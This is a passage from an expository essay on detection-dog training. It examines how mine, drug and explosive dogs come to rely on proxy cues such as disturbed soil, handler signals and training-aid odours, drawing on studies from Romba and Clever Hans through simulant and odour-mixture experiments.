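Romba gave no numbers for either group in 1974. The closest count is in his 1970 report, where four of the eight dogs in one test sat at empty holes. Five of the eight sat at holes where the researchers had buried milk cartons, bottles and cans. Romba did not report which dogs sat at which holes. If the four that sat at empty holes were among the five, four dogs followed the digging, one sat only where something was buried, and three sat at neither kind of hole. Those three may have recognised something specific to mines. In 1970 Romba wrote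 that there was "perhaps" some such recognition, but in 1974 he described only the two strategies. Four of eight is not a majority, so his statement that "most" dogs followed the digging presumably rests on the many other dogs he had watched.

### The strategies compared

An invented example shows why the strategies are hard to tell apart in training. Suppose three dogs search the same lanes. The first does what the trainers want: it checks all the ground and sits only when it smells a mine. The second sits wherever it finds traces of digging. The third follows those traces and sits only if there is an object in the ground. Without traces to follow, it notices only the objects it happens to walk over, say three in ten. The mines are shallow enough to smell unless otherwise noted in the table.

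| Lane | Sits at mine odour | Sits at traces of digging | Checks for any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh mines | 10 found | 10 found | 10 found |
| Ten fresh mines and ten refilled empty holes | 10 found | 10 found, 10 false alerts | 10 found |
| Ten old mines with no surface traces | 10 found | None found | 3 found |
| Ten fresh mines with a cigarette pack buried beside the path after each | 10 found | 10 found, 10 false alerts | 10 found, 10 false alerts |
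| Ten fresh mines too deep to smell | None found | 10 found | None found |

None of the three dogs makes an error on the first lane. The dog that follows digging fails at the empty holes, while the dog that checks for objects still performs like the ideal dog. The object-checking dog does worse than the ideal dog on only two lanes. It gives false alerts on the lane with buried rubbish, and it misses seven mines on the lane of old mines, where it has no surface traces to follow.

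The last lane is the most awkward for a trainer because it rewards only the dog with the wrong strategy. That dog finds every mine by following traces of digging, so each reward is still for sitting at a real mine. The dog that has learned exactly what the trainer wanted finds none and earns no food. Romba thought something like this happened in practice, and that a dog faced with a mine it could not smell learned to treat traces of digging as its signal to sit.

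### Why training left the strategy to chance

Trainers in the new programme had no single odour to teach. Soldiers might encounter American, foreign or home-made explosives, and Romba could find no metal, plastic, coating or explosive that was common enough among them. The trainers therefore used a range of disarmed mines and a wire cage full of randomly varied mine parts. Romba concluded that this left the dogs' mine-finding strategy "to chance".

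Loosened soil and human scent had the advantage over the target's smell in cue competition because they were present nearly every time, while the target's smell was weak and kept changing.

The official training method encouraged this further. The Department of the Army's *Mine and Tunnel Dog Training and Employment* (1973) told trainers to bury targets 1 to 12 inches deep. Romba put the depth limit for detecting a small plastic mine at two inches in loose granular soil, and much less once the soil had settled. Larger mines may be easier to smell, but trainers who followed the manual would probably have rewarded some dogs for sitting at mines the dogs could not smell.

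To move up a level, a dog had to find 70 percent of the targets at first and 80 percent later. Handlers recorded false alerts on a score sheet, but the standards for advancing set no limit on them, so a dog that sat at every patch of loosened soil could have passed.

The manual also covered training dogs to find tunnels, bunkers and pits. Trainers dug holes a foot wide, covered them with grass and twigs, and taught the dogs to respond to them as they did to other targets. The manual advised trainers to stir up the earth inside and, if they liked, to add a piece of recently worn clothing. This was a correct reward for a dog that was supposed to find tunnels, but it also meant that the dog earned food for sitting at a hole that contained loose soil and human scent but no mine. The same manual listed freshly turned earth among the distinctive scents by which a dog might recognise a mine, and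 promised commanders reliable detection only of "recently emplaced" mines. The dogs' use of digging as a cue was evidently known when the manual was written and was not regarded as a fault.

### The side-by-side plots

In a 1974 study at Fort Benning in Georgia, Romba tried to teach the dogs to check for an object instead of stopping at disturbed soil. The existing method taught every skill at once on practice trails. Romba instead taught the dogs to move ahead of the handler, search, and recognise a target as separate skills.

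For recognition, the trainers cut ten parallel trails through dense brush, each 60 metres long, and laid out ten pairs of plots along each trail. Each plot was about a foot and a half square and framed with wooden dowels. Only one plot in each pair held a target. Both had the same covering, and Romba stated that the target was the only difference between them, so the trainers must have disturbed the soil in both.

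The dog stopped at the edge of the frame while the trainer stood on the far side, facing it. The dog could compare the two plots by moving its head. If it sniffed at the plot with the target for at least three seconds, the trainer said "good" and gave it food, then repeated this at the same plot before moving on. Sniffing at the other plot was not rewarded. The dog ran the trail in both directions, for 40 rewards, and usually did the same on a second field. At first the target lay in full view on the ground, and the trainers gradually hid it.

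The arrangement corrected several faults of the practice trails. Loosened soil was now present with or without food, so the dog could no longer use it to find food. The scent of people and other dogs spread over both plots, so many dogs could use the same field without learning to follow one another. The dog also learned immediately which smells earned food and got far more practice in a day than it could on a trail.

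But a dog could not learn from the plots to recognise mines specifically. The dogs always compared a target with bare soil, so a dog that sniffed for any foreign object would have been right every time. To teach the difference, the trainers would have needed to put a cigarette pack or a milk carton in the other plot. Romba did not attempt this because he had decided that checking for a foreign object was good enough for a dog that had to find every kind of mine.

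### Putting the search back together

The search training, by contrast, taught emplacement cues deliberately. The trainers first placed the wire cage on a sweat-soaked undershirt, or on a spot where someone had sat for a minute, so the dog would connect human scent with the target. Next they put the cage on loosened earth, and then in crushed grass. Once the dog followed all three scents, the trainers sometimes left the scents without a target. If the dog sat there anyway, the trainer ignored it and walked on.

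This was meant to teach the dog to search when it smelled digging but to sit only when it found an object. The simple learning rule described earlier cannot represent this distinction well, because it gives loosened soil a single value that falls with each unrewarded hole. A real dog can learn that a scent is worth investigating but not worth sitting at.

The search training went well, and the dogs steadily got faster at finding objects off the trail. Romba called the results on the plots mixed, and the study did not produce fully trained mine dogs. The trainers found the work tiring and hard to manage. The dogs' behaviour sometimes broke down. Romba attributed this mainly to the trainers' errors in giving rewards, and also to a lack of experimental data on what influenced the dogs in that setting. He published no scores and did not say how many dogs took part, so readers cannot tell how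 close the method came to working.

It may also have been too different from the real task. On the plots, one of two places always held a target, so a dog could succeed by choosing the one that smelled stronger. On a trail, a dog has to judge a single patch of ground with nothing to compare it to, and should usually keep walking. Romba recommended a method closer to trail work, in which the dog would examine single plots about ten feet apart and earn food for sitting at those that held an object. Several dogs would sit at every plot beforehand, so that their scent would not identify the right ones. The study ended before anyone could try this method.

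### The case for following the digging

Romba did not want to stop the dogs from noticing emplacement cues, such as human scent and loosened soil, because he thought they needed those cues to do the job. The Army expected a dog to find buried mines up to ten feet upwind of its path while moving at two or three kilometres an hour. But Romba's tests suggested that a dog could smell a mine lying in grass or light brush only if the dog passed within two feet of it. For a mine buried near the maximum detectable depth, the dog's nose had to touch the ground above it. A dog that ignored emplacement cues would have had to sniff nearly every inch of the route, which would have been far too slow for a patrol.

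This also makes the grenade test harder to interpret. The grenades lay two or three feet from the trail, so the dogs may have missed most of them because they were too far away to smell, not because the dogs failed to recognise them.

Emplacement cues are useful even when the mine is too deep to smell. Romba suggested that if a dog searched one place intensely and then moved on without sitting, the handler should mark the spot, since there might be a mine below the dog's range. A sit then means that the dog has found an object, while an intense search without a sit means only that somebody has probably been digging.

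In Vietnam, the mine dogs' attraction to disturbed soil had other benefits. During the six-month evaluation, they responded 21 times to tunnels, weapons caches, foxholes and punji pits (concealed pits lined with sharpened stakes), all of which soldiers were glad to know about. A false alert delays a patrol by some minutes of careful probing, while a missed mine can kill someone, so a commander might reasonably prefer a dog that alerts too often.

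The Army could also find dogs valuable without knowing which cues they used. In *Mine-Detecting Canines*, Nolan and Gravitte (1977) tested 15 dogs in Wisconsin and the Arizona desert and judged dogs the most effective mine detectors then available. They made only a cursory attempt to find out which senses the dogs relied on, and warned readers not to assume it was simply smell.

The argument is strongest where mines are recent and the enemy does most of the digging. On a farm, or on a battlefield full of shell holes, the dog would stop constantly, and soldiers who keep finding nothing may begin to ignore it. An enemy who knew how the dogs worked could also dig empty holes to mislead them. Old minefields are the worst case, because no disturbed soil or human scent remains to prompt a search. In the Vietnam evaluation, several of the confirmed misses were explosives that had been in place for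 a long time. The Army was already developing a separate kind of mine dog for such fields, the one Breland and Bailey trained, on the assumption that the smell of the mine would be the only cue left.

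## Detection dogs that followed their handlers

A dog searching an old minefield has no fresh digging to follow, but it still works a few feet from its handler. If the handler knows or suspects where the target is, he may slow down, stare or tighten the leash there, and the dog can learn to respond to him instead of the smell. This is called handler cueing, and it is usually unintentional. The classic demonstration of an animal following such cues involved a horse.

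### The horse that stopped at the right number

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to multiply and divide. In the summer of 1904 a zoologist named Schillings got correct answers from him while von Osten was away, which made a trick by the owner less likely. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager and several scientists, looked for deliberate signals and found none. They said they had also ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind, and many people wrongly took this to mean that Hans could think.

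The psychologist Carl Stumpf was one of the thirteen. In his introduction to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), he admitted that he had not expected the cue to be a movement, because he could not believe that a horse would see something a circus manager had missed. He had thought some kind of whisper through the nose was more likely.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the experiments that autumn. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) describes a test in which von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, and Hans had to add the two. Neither man heard the other's number, so neither knew the sum. In other tests, Hans wore blinders so he could not see the questioner.

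Hans answered reliably only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Popular accounts such as Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* put his score at 89 percent when von Osten knew the answer and Hans could see him, and at 6 percent when von Osten did not know.

Pfungst then worked out the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads came up a little, and he stopped. These two movements let Hans answer any sum, as long as the questioner knew the answer.

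The signal was hard to see or suppress, even for people who knew about it. Schillings told later visitors what movement to look for, but they still insisted there was nothing to see. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) reports that Pfungst had trouble holding back his own cues. A dog handler who sincerely denies giving a signal may therefore be wrong.

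### What a handler can give away

Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, tells dog users in its *Detection dog guidance note series* (2021) that animals learn from people's actions, among other stimuli. In *Cueing and Probable Cause* (2011), the lawyer John Ensminger and the dog trainer L. E. Papet list specific cues from handlers, based on Papet's work training and testing dog teams for homeland security. Handlers changed the pitch or volume of their voices, praised the dog too soon, or reached for the reward before the dog had alerted. They circled back to places the dog had already sniffed, stared at a likely hiding place, tapped it repeatedly, or stood still beside it.

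Some of these actions restrict the dog's movement as well as giving it a hint. When a handler stops walking, a leashed dog has to stop too, so it has longer to sniff that spot and can't search elsewhere.

Handlers can cue their dogs even when they know that someone is filming them. Ensminger and Papet cite an experiment in which dogs smelled fragments of a car bomb and then followed a person's trail. Two dogs alerted to the wrong person, and the researchers concluded from the videotapes that the handlers had cued them.

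A handler can cue a dog without knowing where the target is. In an Iowa drug case, a handler walked backwards in front of his dog, tapping the car and saying "Drugs!" The court reasoned that he could not have cued the dog to the place where officers found the drugs unless he had known they were there. Ensminger and Papet call this reasoning incorrect, because handlers can also cue dogs where there are no drugs. A handler who only suspects that drugs are in a certain place can cue the dog to it, and sometimes the suspicion will be right.

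### Searching an empty church

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) describes the best-known experiment on detection dogs and their handlers' beliefs. The experiment used 18 dog teams from American law-enforcement agencies. According to the trade publication AviationPros, 13 of the dogs searched for drugs, three for explosives and two for both. Every team had agency certification, and the dogs had two to seven years of experience.

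According to the university's press release (UC Davis Health, 2011), the teams searched four rooms of a church that none of them had visited before. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of their target scents, and that a piece of red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms. In fact, they had hidden no drugs or explosives in any room.

One room had only the red paper. Another had hidden sausages and tennis balls, which might interest a dog but were not its targets. A third had both, with the paper placed where the sausages and balls were hidden, and the fourth had neither. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time, and different teams took the rooms in different orders. Whenever a handler reported an alert, an observer who did not know how the rooms were set up recorded the location.

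The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. Eighteen teams made eight searches each, or 144 in total, so there were about one and a half alerts per search. Ensminger and Papet note that only 15 percent of the searches had no alerts, and that one team apparently made no false alerts at all. That team accounts for eight of the roughly 22 searches without alerts, so the other 17 teams completed only about one in ten of their searches without one.

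The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but the paper affected where the alerts were. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the marked place than anywhere else, and the paper drew more alerts than the sausages and balls did. Searches with no alerts were more common in the rooms without paper.

We cannot tell how many of the 225 false alerts would have happened anyway, because no team searched a room that its handler believed to be empty. Even in the rooms without paper, handlers had heard that there might be up to three targets. The clustering at the paper is better evidence than the total, because it comes from comparing places within the same rooms, where other sources of error should have been much the same.

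### Criticisms of the church study

Ensminger and Papet's most serious objection is that the experimenter may have left drug and gunpowder odour in the rooms. To convince the handlers that she was hiding targets, she had briefly set down two containers in each room at the start of every testing day. One held twelve half-ounce samples of marijuana and the other held twelve half-ounce samples of gunpowder, all sealed in three layers of plastic. The gunpowder totalled about 170 grams, whereas many trainers use one to ten grams. The researchers did not include a room where the containers had never been, so they had no true blank search for comparison.

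Lit and colleagues answered that no dog had alerted near the door where the containers had stood, and that dogs learn to find the source of a scent rather than scattered traces of it. Ensminger and Papet dispute the second point because trainers commonly teach dogs to follow scattered scent to its source. Leftover odour might explain some of the 225 alerts, but it doesn't explain why so many were at the red paper. The odour should have been no stronger there than elsewhere, unless whoever put up the paper had traces on their hands.

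Some of the handlers suggested that dogs had alerted where earlier dogs had left saliva. Romba's mine dogs had also searched hard at places where another dog had sat. The researchers replied that saliva would not explain the difference between marked and unmarked rooms. It could still have amplified that difference if the first few dogs sat at the paper because of their handlers and their scent then attracted later dogs. But the dogs alerted at many different places, which limits how many of the alerts this could explain.

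Some dogs also alerted at art supplies and a first-aid kit in the church. Ensminger and Papet point out that such things may contain chemicals related to drugs. This too may help explain the total number of alerts more than the alerts at the paper.

They also question how often handlers face the situation the study created. When researchers tell a handler exactly where the drugs are, the handler is like an officer with a reliable tip that a suspect has just left marijuana in a particular car. At an ordinary traffic stop, the officer may only find the driver's behaviour suspicious. The study did not test weaker expectations, which might have weaker effects.

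### Who made the mistake?

The study cannot fully determine whether the dogs responded to their handlers or the handlers reported alerts that did not occur. The observers recorded what the handlers called and did not judge whether the dog had alerted. Nobody filmed the searches, so nobody could check the calls afterwards.

Suppose a handler walks up to the red paper with a dog trained to sit at a find. The handler might slow down and stare, and the dog might sit in response. Or the dog might only sniff the paper a little longer than usual, and the handler, expecting an alert, might mistake this for one. The handler might also report an alert without believing there was one, to avoid seeming to have an incompetent dog. The observer would record the same result in all three cases, but the dog followed its handler only in the first.

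Lit and colleagues worded their conclusion to cover all three possibilities, writing that belief had increased "handler identification of detection dog alerts". UC Davis Health reports that Lit called for repeating the study on video to look for hidden cues.

Handlers may misread a dog's behaviour or interpret it generously, because working dogs do not always give a clear alert. In *Insights from the field*, a 2026 interview study, handlers acknowledged that a dog's response could be subtle or ambiguous and that they had to judge it from their experience of that dog. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska case involving Robbie, a dog that had learned to scratch where the smell of drugs was strongest. At one traffic stop he did not scratch, but the state trooper handling him said that Robbie had alerted by sniffing more intensely, a change that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would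 notice. Defence experts thought the trooper might have cued even this by changing hands on the leash or by stopping. The court required a sign that other people could see, and excluded the evidence.

Any claim about what the dogs learned depends heavily on whether the dog or the handler made the mistake. If the handlers only imagined the alerts, the dogs may have learned the right cue and followed it correctly. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone deciding whether to search a car, because either way the alert adds nothing to what the officer already suspected.

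### Later experiments

Lit, a former detection dog handler, later called the study "a real career-ender", according to WSIU, a public radio station in Illinois. Many handlers felt that the researchers had tricked them.

One response to the study was an experiment with police dogs, published in 2012 on the website of the dog trainer Roger Abrantes. It concluded that the dogs found their target scents regardless of what their handlers believed. The blog post *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), which compares the two studies, adds that false alerts increased with the handlers' beliefs, but not by a statistically significant amount. This does not show that belief has no effect, because a small experiment can easily miss a moderate one.

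DeChant and colleagues ran a larger experiment and filmed it. They tested 20 professional teams, whose dogs searched for explosives, drugs, bed bugs or fire accelerants, and 39 teams from the hobby of sport detection, whose dogs searched for birch oil. Every team searched three areas. The first two held one target each and the third held none. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the rest only that there were three areas.

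If expecting a find produces false alerts, teams with uninformed handlers should have given more of them in the empty area. Eight of the 20 professional teams and 20 of the 39 sport teams gave a false alert there, but the handlers' knowledge made no detectable difference in either group.

In the sport group, uninformed handlers searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer on average than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. A dog may look back when it cannot find anything and its handler keeps waiting, but looking back also gives it more chances to pick up a cue. The professional dogs seldom looked back, and whether their handlers were informed made no clear difference to how long they searched.

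This null result is weaker than it appears, because the instructions may not have changed what the handlers believed. In a survey afterwards, informed handlers reported expecting to find something in the last area as much as uninformed handlers did. Many teams had missed a target earlier, so an informed handler could reasonably have thought one was still to come. Each professional group also had only ten teams, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

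Eight informed sport handlers had found both targets and so could work out that the last area was empty, but two of them still called an alert there. They presumably trusted the dog over their own count, or had lost track of it. Some false alerts therefore have causes other than a handler's belief that there is something to find. In the first two areas, the sport dogs' false alerts came about 20 seconds later in the search than their correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has searched for a while without success may alert in the hope of a reward.

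The films also showed that when a team missed a target, the sport dogs had sniffed at its location for three seconds longer than at a similar place nearby, and the professional dogs for nine and a half seconds longer. The dogs had apparently noticed something, but the handlers had not seen an alert. DeChant and colleagues suggest that handlers could learn to use this extra sniffing, but warn that a handler who strongly expects a find might mistake the same behaviour for one when there is no target.

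A second experiment tested cues from a bystander. The 14 professional and 39 sport handlers didn't know where the target was, but a judge did. She watched the dog in one search and faced the wall in the other. Accuracy was about the same in both. The judge was a researcher who knew about Clever Hans and was trying not to give anything away, so a colleague who badly wanted the dog to succeed might have had more influence.

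Dogs also respond to who is handling them. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs found significantly more targets with one handler than with a second, and three would not work for the second handler at all. The dogs were more distracted with the second handler and spent less time sniffing, which is enough to explain the difference without assuming that the first handler had been cueing them.

Together, these experiments support the claim that telling a handler exactly where a target is makes a reported alert there more likely. This claim is narrower than the one people often draw from the church study. The experiments do not establish that vaguer expectations raise the number of false alerts, or that dogs cause most of the errors.

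### Paying the dog for agreeing

None of these experiments tested how a dog learns to follow its handler. This could happen in two ways, one with correct rewards and one with incorrect rewards.

Von Osten knew the answers, so he gave Hans food for the right number of taps. His head movement merely accompanied these rewards, as loosened soil accompanies a freshly buried mine. A dog handler who hides the training targets himself creates the same situation. He rewards the dog only at real targets, but he also stiffens or slows down at each one.

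On a real search, the handler does not know where the target is. If he feeds or praises the dog as soon as it sits where he expected a find, he rewards it whether or not a target is there.

An invented example shows how much this changes. There are 100 places to search, and ten of them hold drugs. One dog sits only where it smells drugs, while the other sits wherever its handler's behaviour shows suspicion. In training, the handler knows which ten places hold drugs. On a real search, he suspects 20 places and is right about six of them. The table shows how many rewards each dog earns.

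| Situation | Dog that follows odour | Dog that follows its handler |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the handler knows the ten places and pays for sits there | 10 | 10 |
| Real search: the handler pays only after someone finds drugs | 10 | 6 |
| Real search: the handler pays at once for any sit where he expected drugs | 6 | 20 |

In training, both dogs get the same number of rewards, so neither habit is reinforced more than the other. On a search where the handler gives food only after a confirmed find, the dog that follows him gets nothing for 14 of its 20 sits, and the habit should weaken. If he instead rewards sits where he expects a find, that dog gets 20 rewards, while the dog that follows odour gets only 6 for its 10 finds. Few handlers would ignore the other four finds, but even if he rewarded those too, the dog that follows odour would get 10 rewards, half as many as the other dog.

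The process can then reinforce itself. The handler expects a find and shows that he does, the dog sits, and the handler rewards it. The next time, the dog sits at a fainter sign of the handler's interest. The dog now seems to confirm his suspicions more and more often, which gives him more reason to trust both the dog and himself. Because the reward itself is wrong, this case resembles reward misspecification more than Clever Hans does.

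A search that finds nothing should break the loop, but the handler can blame residual odour, the smell that drugs leave behind after someone removes them. Ensminger and Papet cite testimony in one case that a trained dog might detect it for up to 72 hours. This explanation is sometimes true and usually impossible to check, so a handler can go on believing that the dog was right. In an Arizona case, a dog alerted on nearly every vehicle it sniffed, and its handler blamed residual odour. The trial judge remarked that if almost every vehicle smelled of drugs, it was hard to see why anyone needed a dog. The judge also noted that the dog had given false alerts during certification, where residual odour was a less likely explanation. The court suspected cueing, but the same record would fit a dog that had learned to sit often without being cued.

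There is little direct evidence for the loop. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to follow dogs for months while varying who decides on the reward. Indirectly, DeChant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between false alerts and how often teams practised in empty areas or without anyone present knowing the answer. If handlers' mistaken rewards were a major cause of false alerts, teams that often practised in these ways should have given fewer of them. But the study relied on handlers' accounts of their own training, and the sample was small.

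A trainer can break the loop by confirming the find before rewarding the dog, as Breland and Bailey did by having a second handler probe for the mine before the dog got its food. A 2026 study of explosives dogs, *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, took the decision to reward away from the handler. Neither the handler nor the operator watching by video knew which box held the target, and the handler stood with his back to the dog. When the dog alerted, the operator entered the box number into a computer, which turned on a green light if the dog was right and a red one if it was wrong. The handler rewarded the dog only when the light was green.

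## Substitute targets in training: simulated explosives and the Cat Island dogs

A light that turns green for the right box keeps a handler from rewarding his own guesses, but it cannot correct for what the trainers put in the box. Explosives are dangerous to store and carry, regulations limit who may keep them, and some sites forbid them, so trainers often cannot use the real target and rely on training aids. According to *A Review of the Types of Training Aids Used for Canine Detection* (2020), an aid may be the genuine material, something made from it (such as cotton that has absorbed its odour), or a simulant, which imitates the odour with other chemicals and contains no explosive.

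A dog trained on a stand-in, whether a captured tank or a spoonful of powder, has to treat it as a sample of a wider category. The dog may learn too narrow a category and ignore a bomb that smells slightly different from the sample, or learn too broad a category and alert to harmless things that share part of the odour. Practice with the same sample reveals neither mistake. The sample will almost certainly differ somewhat from the real target, because the odour of a single substance varies with its age, place of manufacture, quantity and surroundings, as *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* points out.

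### What an explosive smells of

A dog detects an explosive by smelling its vapour, and the explosive compound itself may supply little of that vapour. *Evaluation of the odor compounds sensed by explosive-detecting canines*, a master's thesis supervised by the chemist John Goodpaster, found that breakdown products, plasticizers and chemical markers were more common in the vapour than the explosives themselves. The military plastic explosive C-4, for example, is mostly RDX, but its vapour can include cyclohexanone, a solvent used in manufacturing, and 2-ethyl-1-hexanol, a breakdown product of the plasticizer that keeps C-4 soft. The vapour can also include DMNB, a marker added to make the explosive easier to detect. TNT often gives off an impurity, 2,4-dinitrotoluene (DNT).

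A dog that finds C-4 by its solvent is using a proxy cue, much as a mine dog does when it follows loosened soil. The solvent is a safer cue than the soil because it is inside the bomb. It still fails if another factory uses a different solvent, or if the same chemical is in something harmless. Drug dogs use a similar proxy for cocaine. Two research groups found that they respond to methyl benzoate, a breakdown product that snapdragon flowers also give off, and not to the cocaine molecule.

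*On the smell of Composition C-4* (2014) describes the question as still under debate for explosives. *Evaluation of Odor Compounds Sensed by Explosives-Detecting Canines*, another thesis from Goodpaster's students, reports trials with 33 dog teams from eight government agencies. The dogs responded more to DNT than to TNT. With C-4, they showed some response to the solvent and the marker but responded most strongly to the complete explosive. A substitute that copies one ingredient of C-4 may therefore reproduce only part of what the dogs learned.

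### Dogs trained on simulants

Kranz, Strange and Goodpaster (2014), in *Fooling fido*, tested commercial simulants of TNT, C-4 and a smokeless powder. The simulants' vapours contained many of the same chemicals as those of the genuine explosives. The simulated C-4, for instance, gave off cyclohexanone, 2-ethyl-1-hexanol and DMNB. But when dogs searched a row of identical containers, those trained on either the simulants or the genuine explosives did poorly at detecting the other. Alert rates in these crossed tests were 0 to 25 percent, according to the 2020 review.

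Both groups could find what they had trained on, so a trainer who trained and tested dogs with the same simulant would have passed dogs that missed most real bombs.

Other simulants have done no better. The review describes a test in which only one of 12 trained drug dogs alerted to a heroin simulant, and none alerted to a marijuana one. It suggests that simulants may fail because they leave out some vapours, release them in the wrong proportions, or give off far more odour than the real substance. The powder or plastic that holds the chemicals also has its own smell, which a dog can learn as part of the target unless its trainer also presents the empty packaging without a reward. Simulants can work when they are built around the chemical that dogs use to identify the real substance, and methyl benzoate is the best-supported example.

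Some working dogs also recognize real explosives poorly, though the cause is harder to identify. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (2026) reports that dog teams detected TNT less often than other targets. Handlers said they had little access to TNT, and the paper suggests that organizations may be relying on substitutes. But the researchers did not measure how often each dog had trained with TNT, so they could not tell how much limited exposure affected detection.

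### Genuine samples that were too narrow

Using the real substance does not solve the problem if every sample is alike. Lazarowski and Dorman trained dogs on pure potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some home-made bombs, and tested them on four explosive mixtures that contained it. *Canine Olfaction* reports that 87 percent of the dogs missed at least one of the four. Later papers often summarize this less carefully, as 87 percent of the dogs failing to recognize the mixtures. A dog that found three mixtures and missed one counts as a failure, so the figure is not a miss rate. It is still alarming, because a bomb dog that misses one common recipe is unsafe.

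The purity of the training samples was also the problem in a smaller study. Černá, Pinc and Pachmáň (2011), in *Ability of explosives detector dogs to generalize odor of TNT*, tested five dogs that had trained on pure flaked TNT. The dogs found the flakes without error but did not respond to TNT of a different origin.

Dogs can even learn the amount of a substance as part of what defines the target. Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, investigated an incident in which two certified dogs sniffed an abandoned bag and gave no alert. The bag held 13 kilograms of what appeared to be a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. The dogs' agency normally trained with 30 grams of such a mixture, less than 1/400 of the amount in the bag.

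The agency tested all seven of its teams in a single day, without telling the handlers where the explosives were.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Bag in a field with the usual 30 g training sample | 7 of 7 dogs alerted |
| Similar bag with the 13 kg of confiscated explosive | 2 of 7 alerted |
| Line of boxes, one with 30 g of the confiscated explosive | 10 alerts in 14 trials |
| Line of bags, one with the 13 kg, after training on 30 g of it | 3 of 7 on the first trial, 5 on the second, 6 on the third |

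The unusual setting did not cause the failures, because every dog found the training sample in the same field. The two dogs that alerted to the large bag had also alerted to at least one bag of newspaper, so they may have been guessing. The difference in recipe explains some of the failure, since the dogs were less reliable with 30 grams of the confiscated material than with their own sample. Quantity seems to explain more. After learning the new recipe in small amounts, most dogs still missed the large bag at first, and they improved once they were rewarded for finding it. With only seven dogs, these comparisons are imprecise, but they suggest that dogs need practice with large samples, which agencies restrict for safety.

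### When every sample shares one smell

A dog trained on contaminated samples can learn to treat several targets as one. The 2020 review describes a 1997 study by Hallowell and colleagues in which dogs were trained on nine genuine explosives but could identify only the one that evaporated most readily. The trainers had stored all nine in the same bunker, where their vapours mixed. If every sample carried the strongest odour, a dog could earn all its rewards by learning that odour alone.

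Kane, Cupp and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of training paradigm on dogs' (Canis familiaris) acquisition and generalization*, trained seven dogs on the combined vapours of C-4, TNT, ammonium nitrate and detonating cord. The dogs learned the blend quickly, in an average of 11 sessions, but when tested on each ingredient alone, they responded mostly to C-4 and hardly at all to the others. Dogs can detect C-4 at lower concentrations than TNT or ammonium nitrate, so Kane and colleagues suspect overshadowing, the same effect by which loosened soil can crowd out the smell of a mine.

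People also contaminate samples. If one trainer handles every piece of explosive, the dogs may learn his scent as part of the target. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* cites a study of medical detection dogs that had a related problem. The dogs learned to pick out several urine samples from men with prostate cancer, but failed with samples from new patients. They had apparently memorized the training samples instead of learning the smell of the disease.

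### Training on varied samples

The obvious remedy is to vary everything except the target. Hall and Wynne (2018), in *Odor mixture training enhances dogs' olfactory detection of Home-Made Explosive precursors*, tested this with four dogs and two bomb ingredients, ammonium nitrate and hydrogen peroxide. In one training method, the dog sniffed the pure ingredient on some trials and harmless odours on others. In the second, a machine blended a new mixture for every trial, and half the mixtures contained the ingredient. Each dog trained on one ingredient with the first method and on the other ingredient with the second.

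Mixture training was harder at first and produced more false alerts. After 25 days, though, dogs trained this way could find the ingredient among new odours with no loss of accuracy. Dogs trained on the pure ingredient missed it much more often when it was part of a mixture. They learned to find it there after switching to mixture training, so their sense of smell had already been good enough.

Dorman, Foster and Lazarowski (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization*. They trained five dogs on two forms of ammonium nitrate and another five on six forms, then tested whether each group could choose ammonium nitrate mixed with aluminium flakes over aluminium alone. Guessing would be right half the time. The groups chose correctly in 56 and 54 percent of trials, and the extra forms made no difference.

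This is weaker evidence against variety than it first appears, because the dogs performed badly in general during the test sessions. They were right only about 63 percent of the time with odours they had already learned, although they had needed 80 percent in a session during training.

The two experiments also varied different things. Hall and Wynne's dogs smelled each background odour both with and without the bomb ingredient, so only the ingredient indicated the correct response. Refilled empty holes likewise keep disturbed soil from indicating a target. Dorman and colleagues varied the ammonium nitrate but always paired it with unrelated odours, which gave the dogs little practice at picking it out of a mixture.

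Kane and colleagues compared three ways of training 22 dogs to detect a wider range of explosives. One group learned the explosives one at a time. Another learned the blend of four first, then its ingredients separately. A third, the intermixed group, worked with several explosives in each session, but only one per trial. After every dog had learned eight explosives, the researchers tested them on 14 new varieties. The table shows the share of trials on which the dogs alerted.

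| New odour | One at a time | Blend first | Intermixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT varieties | 28% | 25% | 72% |
| Ammonium nitrate varieties | 33% | 54% | 63% |
| Explosives based on PETN, such as detonating cord | 9% | 5% | 23% |
| Plastic explosives | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Harmless odours (false alerts) | 2% | 4% | 7% |

Intermixed training helped most with TNT. The differences for ammonium nitrate could be due to chance, and no method came close to making the dogs reliable with new plastic explosives. All the dogs had learned to find one variety of C-4, but none responded to C-4 from another supplier, Bofors. Chemical analysis suggested that unfamiliar extra odours in the new varieties, rather than the absence of familiar ones, may have put the dogs off.

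The intermixed dogs also gave more false alerts, some of them to PVC, a common plastic. PVC contains 2-ethyl-1-hexanol, which several of the training explosives also contained, so these dogs may have begun to treat that chemical as a target. Teaching a broader category made both correct and false alerts more likely. A seven percent false-alert rate would be a nuisance in a warehouse with thousands of parcels.

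### Routes where nothing is ever hidden

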